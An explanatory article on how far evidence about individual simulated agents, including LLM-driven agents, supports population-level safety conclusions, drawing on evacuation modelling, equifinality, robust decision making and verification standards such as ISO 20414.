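# Inspecting individual LLM agents and trusting population results: lessons from individual-based modelling

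## From individual behaviour to population results

An individual-based model is a computer simulation that represents each member of a population separately and computes population results from what the members do and how they affect one another. *A unified framework for analysis of individual-based models in ecology and beyond* gives coexistence and biodiversity as examples of large-scale patterns that emerge from births, deaths and encounters between individuals. Ecologists use the term "individual-based model", while social scientists and epidemiologists mostly say "agent-based model". The simulated individuals are called agents. An aggregate output is a quantity that describes all the agents together, such as the time a building takes to empty or the number of deaths in an epidemic.

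For most of the method's history, programmers wrote the rules that agents follow. Since about 2023, researchers have also built agents whose decisions come from a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from text how to continue a passage. An LLM agent receives a written description of its situation and returns an action, often with reasons for it. Evaluators now draw safety conclusions from populations of these agents, and they can read each agent's reasons as well as the population totals. People who build individual-based models have long faced the problem of how far evidence about individuals supports results about the population.

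### Two exits

Smyrnakis and Galla (2012), in *Effects of communication and utility-based decision making in a simple model*, put about 2,100 agents in a hall 50 metres long and 10 metres wide. The exit route at one end is 0.8 metres wide, and the one at the other end is twice as wide. Each cell of the floor grid holds one person, so an agent with no free cell ahead has to wait. Some agents walk to the nearest exit and never reconsider. The others have a phone link to one partner elsewhere in the hall. If the partner is heading the other way, the agent learns how fast the partner is moving, works out its travel time to each exit (distance divided by speed) and may turn round, at most once every 30 seconds.

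For an agent alone in the hall, the nearest exit is the right choice. In a full hall without phones, about half the agents chose the narrow exit because it was nearest, and it jammed. Phones helped because agents stuck in the jam heard that people at the other end were moving. With about 60% of agents connected, the hall emptied up to 25% faster than with none. Connecting more agents slowed the evacuation again, because large groups acted on similar information at the same time, turned round repeatedly and walked into people coming the other way. Smyrnakis and Galla traced one agent that turned back after about 50 seconds and again at about 80, each time following its rule correctly. When they let agents change direction every 13 seconds, evacuation only got slower as more agents had phones. When fewer than about one cell in five was occupied, phones made no noticeable difference because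 agents rarely got in each other's way.

Some rough arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why the total is not a sum of isolated choices. Suppose the narrow exit lets one person through per second and the wide exit two. The hall is empty when the slower queue finishes:

$$T = \max\left(\frac{n_{narrow}}{1}, \frac{n_{wide}}{2}\right)$$

If 2,100 people split evenly between the two exits, the narrow exit needs 1,050 seconds. If 700 go to the narrow exit and 1,400 to the wide one, both finish in 700 seconds. The total time depends on how people divide between the exits, which no single agent chooses.

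### Terms for checking a model

*Verification* is checking that a program does what its designer specified. In the hall example, Smyrnakis and Galla write that agents pick the exit with the greatest utility, but they define utility as distance divided by speed, which is travel time. A programmer who implemented both statements literally would send agents to the exit that takes longest to reach. The reported agents do the opposite, so the mistake is presumably only in the wording.

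*Validation* is checking that a model represents its real target well enough for a stated use. For the hall, this means comparing the model with real evacuations. The model might be good enough for estimating the queue at a door but not for deciding whether to text the crowd. In *The Process of Verification and Validation of Building Fire Evacuation Models*, Ronchi, Kuligowski and colleagues (2013) take their definitions of verification and validation from the International Organization for Standardization and repeat a warning from earlier work that validating a model in one scenario does not validate it in another.

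*Calibration* is adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits data. If a fire drill in the hall took 1,050 seconds, a modeller could tune the share of agents that head for the nearest exit until the simulation took 1,050 seconds too.

That fit would not show how people chose between the exits. An even split gives 1,050 seconds, but so does a crowd that ignores the narrow exit, since 2,100 people leaving at two per second also need 1,050. This is *equifinality*, in which different individual behaviours produce the same aggregate output. The difference matters when the building is altered. If the narrow exit's capacity doubled, the evenly split crowd would be out in 525 seconds, while the other crowd would still take 1,050. A modeller who had calibrated to the drill but picked the wrong behaviour would match the drill perfectly and still get the forecast for the altered building wrong.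 In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make the general point about explanation that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is the mechanism that actually produced it.

*Heterogeneity* means differences in behaviour between the individuals in a population. In the hall, some agents have phones and others don't, and in the 30-second version this mixed crowd gets out faster than a crowd where everyone has a phone or one where no one does. A model with the right average behaviour can therefore still get the total wrong if its individuals vary too little.

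*Deep uncertainty* means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the relevant variables. It would apply to the hall if nobody knew whether frightened people act on phone messages. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value outcomes, such as whether the average escape time matters more than the last person's.

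### Coded agents and LLM agents

A coded agent has a rule that anyone can read. *Calibrating parameters of crowd evacuation simulation at strategic, tactical and operational levels* (2021) describes one for choosing an exit. Each exit $e$ gets a score $V_e$, a weighted sum of its distance, the queue at it, the flow of people towards it (with separate weights for exits the agent can and cannot see) and whether it is visible. The probability of choosing it is

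$$P_e = \frac{\exp(V_e)}{\sum_f \exp(V_f)}$$

where the sum runs over all the exits open to the agent. Take only distance and queue, with made-up weights of −0.1 per metre and −0.05 per person waiting. An exit 10 metres away with 40 people queuing scores −3. One 30 metres away with 5 people queuing scores −3.25. The agent picks the nearer exit with probability 0.56. Let the near queue grow to 60 and the probability falls to 0.32. This relation, the probability of each action as a function of the agent's situation, is the agent's *response function*, and here it sits on the page in full. An evaluator can work out what the agent would do in a situation that no simulation has yet produced, and can dispute a particular weight.

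According to *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024), the modeller does not fix an LLM agent's rules completely in advance. The simulation sends the LLM a prompt, a text that sets out the agent's character and circumstances, and the LLM returns a decision. The LLM writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one.

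Like the LLM agent, the coded agent acts partly at random, drawing its exit from a set of probabilities. Both have a response function, but nobody has written down the LLM agent's, so an evaluator cannot look up a weight for queue length. The practical way to learn it is to run the same situation many times, count the actions, then change the situation and count again. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, note that even identical inputs can produce divergent responses, so a single run is weak evidence of an agent's tendencies.

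The unwritten function can also depend on things that no modeller meant to include. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which LLM agents joined a social network one by one and chose whom to befriend, knowing how many friends each member had. A few members became hubs for nearly everyone because the LLM favoured some of the members' names, which were random three-character strings, over others. When the experimenters reshuffled the names at every step, the network looked much more like those that standard models of network growth produce. In a coded model, names could have affected the choice only if someone had written them into the rule.

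Modellers accept this loss of legibility when they believe fixed rules are inadequate. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, used LLM agents to simulate a plaza evacuation under a moving threat because, in their view, such rules cannot capture how people perceive, remember and weigh evidence. Of the agents that knew of a usable exit, 89.5% got out, compared with 1.05% of those that did not. A gap that wide would probably appear under many decision rules, including coded ones, so it does little to show that these agents weigh evidence as people do.

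Unlike coded agents, LLM agents also supply a *rationale*, a written explanation of their own decision. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026), agents with different personalities decide whether to stop and help someone during an evacuation, and explain why. One agent writes that its schedule, among other things, matters more than helping a stranger. This explanation fits the agent's personality, but it is also generated text, produced token by token in the same way as the decision. A rationale written before the agent acts may influence the action, because it becomes part of the text from which the LLM generates that action, whereas one written afterwards cannot. The study leaves comparison with real evacuations to future work.

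Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, distinguish what an LLM agent computes from how the modeller interprets it. The agent computes a probability distribution over the next token. Calling it a hurried commuter is the modeller's interpretation of that computation, and this interpretation needs its own justification.

### Stand-in agents and agents under test

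Safety evaluations use LLM agents in two different roles. *Stand-in agents* represent people. If the 2,100 agents in the hall are supposed to be members of the public, a fire authority wants to know what the public would do, and data on people can show that the agents are wrong. *Agents under test* are studied for their own behaviour and don't represent anyone. If 2,100 LLM agents are each sending jobs to one of two computer servers, the operator needs to know how those agents behave collectively. The same agent can be good in one role and bad in the other. An agent that stays calmer than a frightened person is a defective stand-in, though there may be nothing wrong with it as software. Taillandier and colleagues worry that training LLMs to be helpful and harmless may cause this kind of defect by keeping stand-ins from acting out aggression and conflict, so that the simulation misses disasters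 real people could cause.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM agents as stand-ins for people, using data from an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people, linked in a network, played repeated rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two neighbours who both cooperate earn 7 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two defectors also get nothing. The researchers ran nine LLMs through the same game and kept the one whose overall cooperation came closest to the human level. Cooperation among the chosen agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. Choosing the model this way was a mild form of calibration, so some of the aggregate agreement was due to the selection.

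The individuals matched less well. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The LLM agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. They also responded to their neighbours' previous moves differently than people did. This is a case of equifinality in which one of the two systems compared is real. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports a far larger gap in variability, with LLM responses 20 to 300 times less variable than human ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, the gap depended on the setting and nearly vanished (15 points against 16) on a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. A single correction for missing heterogeneity therefore seems unlikely to work across settings.

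When LLM agents are themselves the subject of a test, no human benchmark is relevant. The test should instead be judged by whether it resembles deployment, with the same models, instructions, memory, tools and partners, and enough agents to matter. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, state that their agents are not proxies for people. They repeatedly paired 24 LLM agents at random and had each pick a letter as a "name", with a reward if the two picks matched. Each agent had a memory of only its last five encounters and no information that it belonged to a group. Every population settled on one shared name, within 15 rounds for most models.

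Some names won much more often than others, even where single agents showed no significant preference when asked before they had any history. When the choice was cut to two names, a preference appeared by an agent's third encounter. After one particular history, an agent chose the name M 85% of the time; after the mirror-image history, it chose the other name, Q, only 45% of the time. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may favour other names or none, but the lesson about method would still hold. An evaluator who questioned fresh agents one at a time would have missed the bias, because it was in how each agent responds to situations that arise only after agents have begun to interact.

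### What sound individuals would imply

Suppose, then, that an evaluator reads the reasoning of a sample of agents and finds it sensible. What follows about the population?

Plausible behaviour by individual agents does not show that the population result is realistic, even though the computer calculates that result from what the agents do. LLM agents make the inference more tempting because they give their reasons in fluent prose that any reader can judge. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, describe a common practice of treating plausible transcripts as evidence that a simulated society is realistic. They object that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text, and that outcomes often depend more on the surroundings (who sees what, in which order, under which constraints) than on what agents say to each other. *Stop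 Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) distinguishes the levels of the agents, their interaction and the collective result. Reading transcripts covers mainly the first. Zhao and colleagues found that papers in the field often treat evidence that agents function well as support for claims about the whole simulation.

An evaluator who looks only at totals can't distinguish between individual behaviours that produce the same total, a problem known as equifinality. For example, a time of 1,050 seconds fits both a crowd that splits evenly between the exits and a crowd that never uses the narrow one, but watching where a dozen agents go is enough to tell them apart. The hall does support the view that only totals count, since every agent there follows a reasonable rule and the exit still jams. Looking only at totals also avoids relying on agents'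 rationales, and it takes less work because nobody has to read thousands of transcripts.

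## Stating the population claim under deep uncertainty

Whether a few transcripts or a single total is enough evidence depends on what someone wants to conclude from the simulation. For example, "the narrow exit jams" can mean at least five different things.

| Claim | Example from the hall | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility: the outcome can happen | A jam can form at the narrow exit | One run in which every step is credible |
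| Frequency: how often it happens | A jam forms in 30% of evacuations | Many runs, with each starting condition as common as it is in reality |
| Explanation: why it happens | The jam forms because people head for the nearest exit | Runs without the suspected cause, and data showing that the cause operates in real crowds |
| Comparison: which intervention does better | Texting the crowd empties the hall sooner than posting stewards | Grounds for thinking that the model gets people's response to each intervention right |
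| Forecast: what will happen | The hall will empty in 18 minutes | A record of correct predictions in similar cases |

A possibility claim needs the least evidence. Suppose a safety officer is sure that a hall with two exits can't jam. One credible simulated jam is reason to reconsider. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calls this an existence proof, because a single plausible model can overturn a mistaken common-sense belief. But if the jam formed because simulated people stood still while the program waited for the LLM's answers, the officer has learned nothing about the hall. Inspecting individual agents is a good way to catch this, since an evaluator can follow the run and look for a step that couldn't happen in reality.

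An evaluator who uses agents to stand in for the public also needs some reason to think people would take each step, because the run only shows that an LLM took it. If the agents themselves are being tested, the run is already an example of the behaviour in question, although that behaviour may occur only under the test conditions.

The same run provides almost no evidence of how often jams occur. After one run with one jam, the standard 95% interval for the probability of a jam is 2.5% to 100%. The 2,100 agents don't narrow it, because they all took part in the same evacuation and so provide only one observation of the crowd. Thirty jams in 100 runs would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%, but this would still be an estimate of how often jams occur in the simulation. If the modeller started every run with a full hall and the real hall is usually half empty, the estimate doesn't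 apply to the real hall.

Equifinality means that reproducing an outcome in simulation, however often, is not enough to explain it. Rerunning the simulation without a suspected cause shows whether that cause matters in the simulation, as reshuffling the names did for the LLM agents that chose friends by name. Finding out whether it also matters in the world requires real-world data.

A model can rank two interventions correctly even when its forecasts for both are wrong. If an evacuation model makes everyone walk 20% too fast, it underestimates how long each plan takes but may well still rank the plans correctly. An error in how people react to text messages affects only the plan that uses them, and can reverse the ranking. Zhao and colleagues accept that where people have already tried an intervention, checking the model against the results may be enough. A new intervention has no results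 to check against, so the evaluator has to rely on the model having the right mechanism. Zhao and colleagues argue that governments used Imperial College London's COVID-19 model, CovidSim, to compare policies when it may have been adequate only for illustration.

A forecast doesn't need an explanation. A barometer, for example, helps predict the weather without producing it. But a forecaster does need a record of being right. Bankes thinks digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions succeeded where most policy models struggled because engineers could check them by experiment. Policy analysts usually can't, because the experiment is impossible, the historical data are too thin, the starting conditions are guesses, or small errors in the inputs grow into large ones in the output. Bankes's example is that nobody can stage World War III several times, and a fire authority similarly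 can't test a model by repeatedly setting fire to a full hall.

### What LLM simulations offer as evidence

Larooij and Törnberg searched a publication database in March 2025 and, after screening the results and following up reference lists, kept 35 papers that used interacting LLM agents to simulate people. One person classified all the papers, and the field has grown since, so the counts describe its early practice. Twenty-two papers relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 of those relied on nothing else. Zhao and colleagues cite the same 22 as papers that used "believability", but the review's category is broader and includes papers whose authors argued that their results resembled well-known social patterns.

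In the review, 14 papers used resemblance to known patterns as a main method, 12 used the judgement of human or LLM raters, and 12 used comparison with data from people. Some papers had more than one main method. Raters' judgements are weak evidence because untrained people struggle to tell AI text from human text, and an LLM that rates another LLM's output may share its faults. Resemblance to known patterns is a problem because the studies that reported them were probably in the LLM's training data, so a simulated society that polarises or follows the herd may be reproducing published findings.

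Human data are better, provided they concern the behaviour at issue. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of a simulation meant to show how a social media algorithm changes what users do. Evidence that the agents share posts as users do would support that purpose much more than evidence that they write like users.

Most of the 35 papers also reported a single run, which may be enough for an exploratory paper that claims only a possibility.

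Cost is part of the explanation. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a small simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, with 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens per interaction. One run takes 100,000 LLM calls and costs about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model as of June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, one run costs $100 and all 1,000 cost $100,000. (The review gives half a million, apparently an arithmetic error.) Cheaper models reduce these figures, but every added parameter multiplies the number of runs.

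### Grading an explanation

Zhao and colleagues' *mechanism plausibility scale* is for models that are supposed to explain something. It describes a model as four components,

$$M = (S, T, I, E)$$

where $S$ is the simulation, $T$ the target phenomenon, $I$ the modeller's intent (a hypothesis about what produces the target, and a statement of what each part of the simulation stands for) and $E$ the evidence. A model moves up a level as it gains each component, in that order. Their running example is a simulated social network of LLM agents.

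At Level 0 there is only a simulation. Researchers let the agents post and reply, and watch what happens.

At Level 1 the researchers have also defined a target precisely enough to tell whether it has occurred. For polarisation, this might be a certain clustering of sentiment scores over time. If the clustering appears, these agents can polarise on this network, and the researchers might expect the same under similar conditions. They can't tell whether the prompts, the network or the algorithm that ranks posts caused it, and even a prompt that ordered the agents to be partisan would be good enough for Level 1.

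Level 2 adds the hypothesis. The researchers might propose that agents engage with posts they agree with, that the ranking algorithm then promotes those posts, and that the agents stand for real users. Switching off the algorithm is now a meaningful experiment, because the researchers have said what it should change. Zhao and colleagues place the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation at this level. Its simulated residents want only some of their neighbours to be like themselves, yet they end up in segregated neighbourhoods. Segregation therefore doesn't require extreme prejudice, but Schelling's thresholds for how many similar neighbours residents want don't come from data on any real city.

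Level 3 requires evidence that could count against the hypothesis. The researchers might take the agents' starting opinions from a survey, then find that weakening the algorithm in the model reduces polarisation, as earlier studies of real platforms had found. The Artificial Anasazi model, which simulates the population of Long House Valley in the American Southwest from 800 to 1350, reaches this level because its harvests are based on tree rings, soil analysis and geology, and its household sizes on anthropological research. Zhao and colleagues put a Level Ω above Level 3, a complete and certain account of the mechanism, which they think no model can reach. One reason is that a mismatch between a model and the data doesn't show which component is faulty.

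Level 3 is easier to reach than its position on the scale suggests, because any relevant evidence qualifies and Zhao and colleagues let each field decide how much is enough. The scale also proved hard to apply. Two reviewers independently graded 15 of the papers from Larooij and Törnberg's review, and their agreement was 0.207, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the difficulty came from confusing evidence about agents with evidence about the population. For example, one paper treated agents sharing news in character as evidence that fake news spread realistically.

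When the reviewers graded the two levels separately, agreement rose to 0.503 for claims about agents but only to 0.255 for claims about the population. The researchers then turned the scale into a checklist, which is probably the better use for it, because an evaluator can ask what the target is, what each part of the simulation stands for and what result would count against the hypothesis without needing to agree with anyone on a grade.

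### Exploratory modelling

A frequency claim depends on how common each starting condition and each kind of behaviour is, which analysts don't know under deep uncertainty. Bankes tells a cautionary tale about the temptation to build one best-estimate model and keep adding detail to it. In the tale, the American military commissions the ultimate combat simulation to guide its purchases. Leading experts design it, and it grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. There is time for only a few runs. Occasionally someone finds a small change that greatly alters the outcome, but nobody can check all the inputs. Its owners eventually abandon it and start work on a successor.

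Bankes argues that the builders went wrong by borrowing their method from models that experiments can check. People can trust such a model if it predicts correctly, and detail is useful if it improves the predictions. Without that test, more detail only makes a model look more realistic. This mistake is easy to make with LLM agents, because their names, moods and conversations take the modeller almost no effort to produce.

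The alternative is *exploratory modelling*, which Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, defines as using computational experiments to help people reason about very uncertain systems. Each run shows what would follow if people behaved in a particular way. The analyst builds several models consistent with what is known, runs them and looks for conclusions that hold in every one. The runs then serve as steps in an argument. For example, if plan B beats plan A even when every doubtful assumption favours A, an analyst can recommend B without knowing which assumptions are true.

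Running one LLM simulation many times is not exploratory modelling in this sense. The reruns show how much the result varies by chance, but because the same LLM makes the decisions in all of them, they can't show what would happen if people behaved differently from these agents. To explore that, the analyst needs different accounts of how people behave, such as coded rules, other prompts or other LLMs.

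Bankes also recommends starting with coarse models and adding detail only where it affects the answer. To limit cost, a modeller could use coded agents, which are cheap to run, to find out which behaviours change the ranking of the plans, then use LLM agents only for those behaviours.

### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, build a decision method on this idea. They ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring. The method is called *robust decision making*, and a robust strategy is one that does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to improve decisions without improving predictions.

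*A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* sets out the procedure as a cycle:

1. Propose a strategy that might be robust.
2. Run it through many plausible futures and identify the clusters in which it does badly.
3. Work out what it would cost to protect the strategy against those futures.
4. Revise the strategy and repeat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire authority has two plans for emptying a large arena. Under Plan A it texts everyone the exit they should use, and under Plan B it posts stewards at the exits. The authority's analysts find three kinds of crowd behaviour plausible and have no basis for giving them probabilities. They simulate both plans under each behaviour and record the evacuation time in minutes.

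| Crowd behaviour | Plan A | Plan B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People follow instructions at once | 20 | 26 | 0 | 6 |
| People confer first, then follow them | 22 | 27 | 0 | 5 |
| People leave by the door they came in | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Mean time | 27.3 | 27.7 | | |
| Maximum regret | | | 10 | 6 |

*Regret* is the time a plan loses compared with the best available plan for the same behaviour. For plan $p$ and behaviour $w$,

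$$R(p, w) = T(p, w) - \min_q T(q, w)$$

where $T$ is the evacuation time and $q$ runs over all the plans. If people leave by the door they came in, A takes 40 minutes and B takes 30, so choosing A costs 10 minutes. Plan A has the lower mean time, by a third of a minute. Plan B has the lower maximum regret, 6 minutes against 10.

Taking the mean assumes that each behaviour has a probability of one third, but the analysts said they didn't have probabilities of that kind. It is more useful to calculate what probability would change the decision. Plan A has the lower expected time if the chance that people leave by the door they came in is below 33.3%, and plan B does if that chance is above 37.5%. Between those figures, the answer depends on how the remaining probability divides between the other two behaviours. The authority therefore needs to know whether roughly a third or more of crowds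 would ignore the instructions, which past evacuations might show, and doesn't need three exact probabilities.

Maximum regret ignores deadlines. If smoke makes the arena deadly after 35 minutes, plan B is safe under all three behaviours and plan A is not. If the limit is 25 minutes, B fails under all three and A under only one. The ranking can also depend on plans that nobody would choose. For example, adding a plan that takes 15, 45 and 60 minutes lowers the best time for the obedient crowd to 15 minutes, even though the plan is terrible for the other two crowds. B's maximum regret then rises to 11 while A's stays at 10, so A now ranks ahead of B although neither plan has changed. An authority that uses regret should therefore publish the full table of times along with the ranking.

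The cycle then continues with a revised plan. Plan A does badly when the crowd ignores its texts, so the authority might design a plan C that sends the texts but also has stewards redirect people if one queue grows much longer than the others. Suppose plan C takes 22, 24 and 32 minutes under the three behaviours. Its regret is 2 minutes under each, and the authority has to decide whether that result justifies paying for both a messaging system and stewards.

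It is easy to see where a plan fails when there are only three behaviours, but a real study may vary a dozen uncertain inputs over thousands of runs, so the analyst needs *scenario discovery*. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines this as a quantitative method in which a scenario is a set of future states where a proposed policy misses its goals. An algorithm searches the database of runs for combinations of inputs associated with failure. Groves and Lempert (*A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, 2007) used this approach for water management in California, deriving the scenarios from the analysis instead of writing them beforehand.

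One common algorithm, PRIM, starts with a box that contains all the runs. It repeatedly shaves a slice off one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial from the modelling toolkit EMA Workbench, applies it to 882 runs, of which 89 have the outcome of interest. All 45 runs in the first box it finds have that outcome, so the box's density is 100%. Its coverage is 51%, since it captures 45 of the 89. The box restricts six inputs, which is a lot for a decision-maker to keep in mind. A simpler box would usually include some runs without the outcome or miss more of those with it. In Parker and colleagues' experiments, users preferred accuracy.

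The tutorial's figure of 89 out of 882 depends on how the analysts spread their runs over the inputs. Different ranges would have given a different share, so the figure doesn't mean that the outcome has a 10% chance. Scenario discovery describes the conditions under which a plan fails. How likely those conditions are is a separate question, but it is often easier to answer than how likely the outcome is, because it concerns a few named inputs.

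### Futures that nobody included

This analysis covers only the futures someone thought of. Suppose a fourth kind of crowd stops to film the fire, and plan B then takes an hour. Nobody could foresee this from B's maximum regret of 6 minutes. Bankes accepts that nobody can examine every plausible model and that analysts must use judgement in choosing which to run. He also writes that exploration can discover facts true of all plausible models, but a sample of models can't normally show that a fact is true of all of them.

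LLM agents sometimes do things that the modeller never listed, so they may well help with brainstorming. But LLMs trained on much the same text could miss the same possibilities, and Larooij and Törnberg warn that LLM behaviour can become erratic in situations far from the training data. Unprecedented emergencies are such situations, so an agent's strange action may be a valuable warning or just an error.

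Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that a single best-estimate forecast covers fewer futures than an ensemble does, and that its users are less likely to notice the gap. An ensemble can also reveal a weakness without covering every future, since one plausible crowd that takes 40 minutes is enough to show that plan A can fail. And a plan can protect people against causes that nobody foresaw if it responds to their effects. Plan C moves the stewards when a queue grows, whether people are filming the fire or looking for their children, but it would not help if the stewards' radios failed. The authority can defend a claim with explicit limits, such as that B has a lower maximum regret than A across these three behaviours when A and B are the only plans on offer.

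## Testing the components first: the practice of evacuation modelling

The evacuation time a model predicts depends on when people set off, how fast they walk, which exit they choose and how quickly they get through the door. A mistake in one of these can cancel a mistake in another. For example, if the simulated people set off a minute too late but walk too fast, the total time may still be right. Evacuation modellers therefore test the parts of a model separately before they compare its total times with a real evacuation.

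### Five components

In a technical note for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ronchi and colleagues proposed 17 verification tests. They divide an evacuation model into five components: pre-evacuation time, movement and navigation, exit usage, route availability, and flow constraints. Pre-evacuation time is how long people wait before they head for safety. Flow constraints are the limits that crowding and the width of doors and stairs put on how many people get through. The table gives one test of each component.

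| Component | Test | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-evacuation time | Put ten people in a room and give the model a distribution of starting delays | Each person starts at the assigned moment, and over repeated runs the delays match the distribution |
| Movement and navigation | One person walks down a 40-metre corridor at 1 metre per second | The walk takes 40 seconds |
| Exit usage | One person with no preference stands equally far from two exits. Then add a second person who always heads for exit 2 | The first person uses exit 2 more often than when alone |
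| Route availability | One person has a choice of two exits, and exit 1 closes after one second | The person doesn't use exit 1 |
| Flow constraints | 100 people leave a room through a door 1 metre wide | The flow never exceeds a set maximum, such as 1.33 people per second |

A model can fail the corridor test even though it looks easy. Many models divide the floor into square cells, and in some of them a person's speed depends on the corridor's direction relative to the grid. Ronchi and colleagues therefore ask testers to repeat the test with the corridor turned by 45 degrees. This error in speed would be hard to notice in a simulation of a whole building.

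The expected result of the exit test comes from research on social influence rather than from a formula, and that research supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A model passes whether the second person raises the use of exit 2 from 50% to 60% or to 100%. For this reason, Ronchi and colleagues don't count such tests as validation. They also point out that some models make no prediction that data could contradict. If the user assigns each simulated person an exit, a tester can verify that the person goes there but can't validate exit choice, because the model doesn't predict it.

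### What became standard

ISO's *Fire safety engineering* (2020), known as ISO 20414, made this approach an international standard for building evacuation models. Its four groups of verification tests cover basic components, behavioural components, the effects of fire on people, and features of particular buildings. It also covers validation of both single components and the whole model. The standard sets no single level of accuracy for all models because the accuracy needed depends on the use, but users should know a model's errors and limits. ISO confirmed the standard in June 2026.

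Ship designers had standard tests earlier. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) published its first guidelines for evacuation models in 2002, and nine of the 17 NIST tests derive from the 2007 version. IMO's *Revised Guidelines on Evacuation Analysis for New and Existing Passenger Ships*, which replaced that version, encourages governments to use its annex on verification and validation when they assess a simulation tool.

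Galea, Deere and colleagues, in *A Validation Data-Set and Suggested Validation Protocol for Ship Evacuation Models*, warn that passing IMO's original tests didn't show that a model could predict a real evacuation. To provide validation data, they recorded an assembly drill on a cruise ship in the Baltic, using infrared tags to track 1,779 passengers from their starting areas to their assembly stations. In most data sets the starting positions are unknown, so modellers can adjust them until the model fits. In this one, modellers can adjust them only within each starting area (50 to 95 metres in size). The researchers excluded 171 tagged people, including some who arrived after the drill had ended and one who took a very roundabout route, so models will probably fit these data better than they would fit a real emergency.

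### How many runs are enough

Evacuation models usually draw delays, speeds and some choices at random, so two runs with the same inputs give different times. Ronchi and colleagues call this *behavioural uncertainty*. Real evacuations vary too. The same people in the same building could take a noticeably different time the next day, so a modeller with data from only one evacuation can't tell whether it was typical.

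IMO's 2007 guidelines fixed the number of runs. As Galea and colleagues describe, designers had to run each scenario 50 times and judge the ship by the 95th percentile, which is roughly the third-longest of the 50 times. Ronchi and colleagues instead suggest continuing until the results settle. After each run $j$, the modeller recalculates the mean total evacuation time $\bar{T}_j$ and works out how much the new run changed it:

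$$c_j = \left|\frac{\bar{T}_j - \bar{T}_{j-1}}{\bar{T}_j}\right|$$

The modeller stops when $c_j$ has stayed below a chosen threshold for a chosen number of consecutive runs. A similar criterion applies to the standard deviation of the total time, and three more apply to the evacuation curve, which plots the time at which each successive person gets out. These three measure the distance between successive average curves, the scaling factor that would best fit one to the other, and the difference in their shapes.

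The note's example uses invented data for 120 people who take very roughly 1,100 to 1,900 seconds to get out. The thresholds are 0.5% for the mean total time, 5% for its standard deviation and 1% for each of the curve measures. Each criterion must be met for ten consecutive runs. The shape of the curve passes after 15 runs, the standard deviation after 25 and the distance between curves after 26. The other two criteria are still failing at 35 runs, so the modeller does 35 more. The scaling factor passes after 40 runs in total and the mean total time after 61.

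A mean that meets the 0.5% threshold can still be off by more than 0.5%. Each new run moves the mean by only $1/j$ of the distance between the new time and the old mean, so $c_j$ tends to shrink as runs accumulate, even if the mean is still inaccurate. With a mean of 1,500 seconds and a standard deviation of 150, the 61st run would typically move the mean by about 2.5 seconds, or 0.2%, but the standard error of the mean would be $150/\sqrt{61}$, about 19 seconds, or 1.3%. Ronchi and colleagues also provide a formula for this error and acknowledge that their criteria are simpler than a full statistical estimate. An evaluator should report the standard error along with the number of runs, and also a high percentile if very slow evacuations are a concern.

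Even a settled evacuation curve doesn't show who left when. It ranks people by the order in which they leave, so two runs can have identical curves even if different people left first or people used different exits.

### Three models of one room

Viswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Comparison Between Crowd Models for Evacuation Planning and Evaluation*, found a case in which this loss of information matters. They used three crowd models to simulate the evacuation of a plain rectangular room with one exit. In the lattice gas model, agents take random steps between grid cells, with a bias towards the exit. In the social force model, each agent accelerates towards the exit while forces push it away from walls and other agents. In the third model, RVO2, each agent picks the velocity closest to its preferred one that will avoid a collision for the next half second. They ran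 each model 100 times at each of several crowd sizes, from 50 to 1,000 agents, and compared six outputs.

The lattice gas and RVO2 models had similar evacuation times for the whole room. The researchers then divided the room into six zones by distance from the exit and compared evacuation times for agents who started in each zone. All three models differed greatly on this measure, which distinguished them better than any other output.

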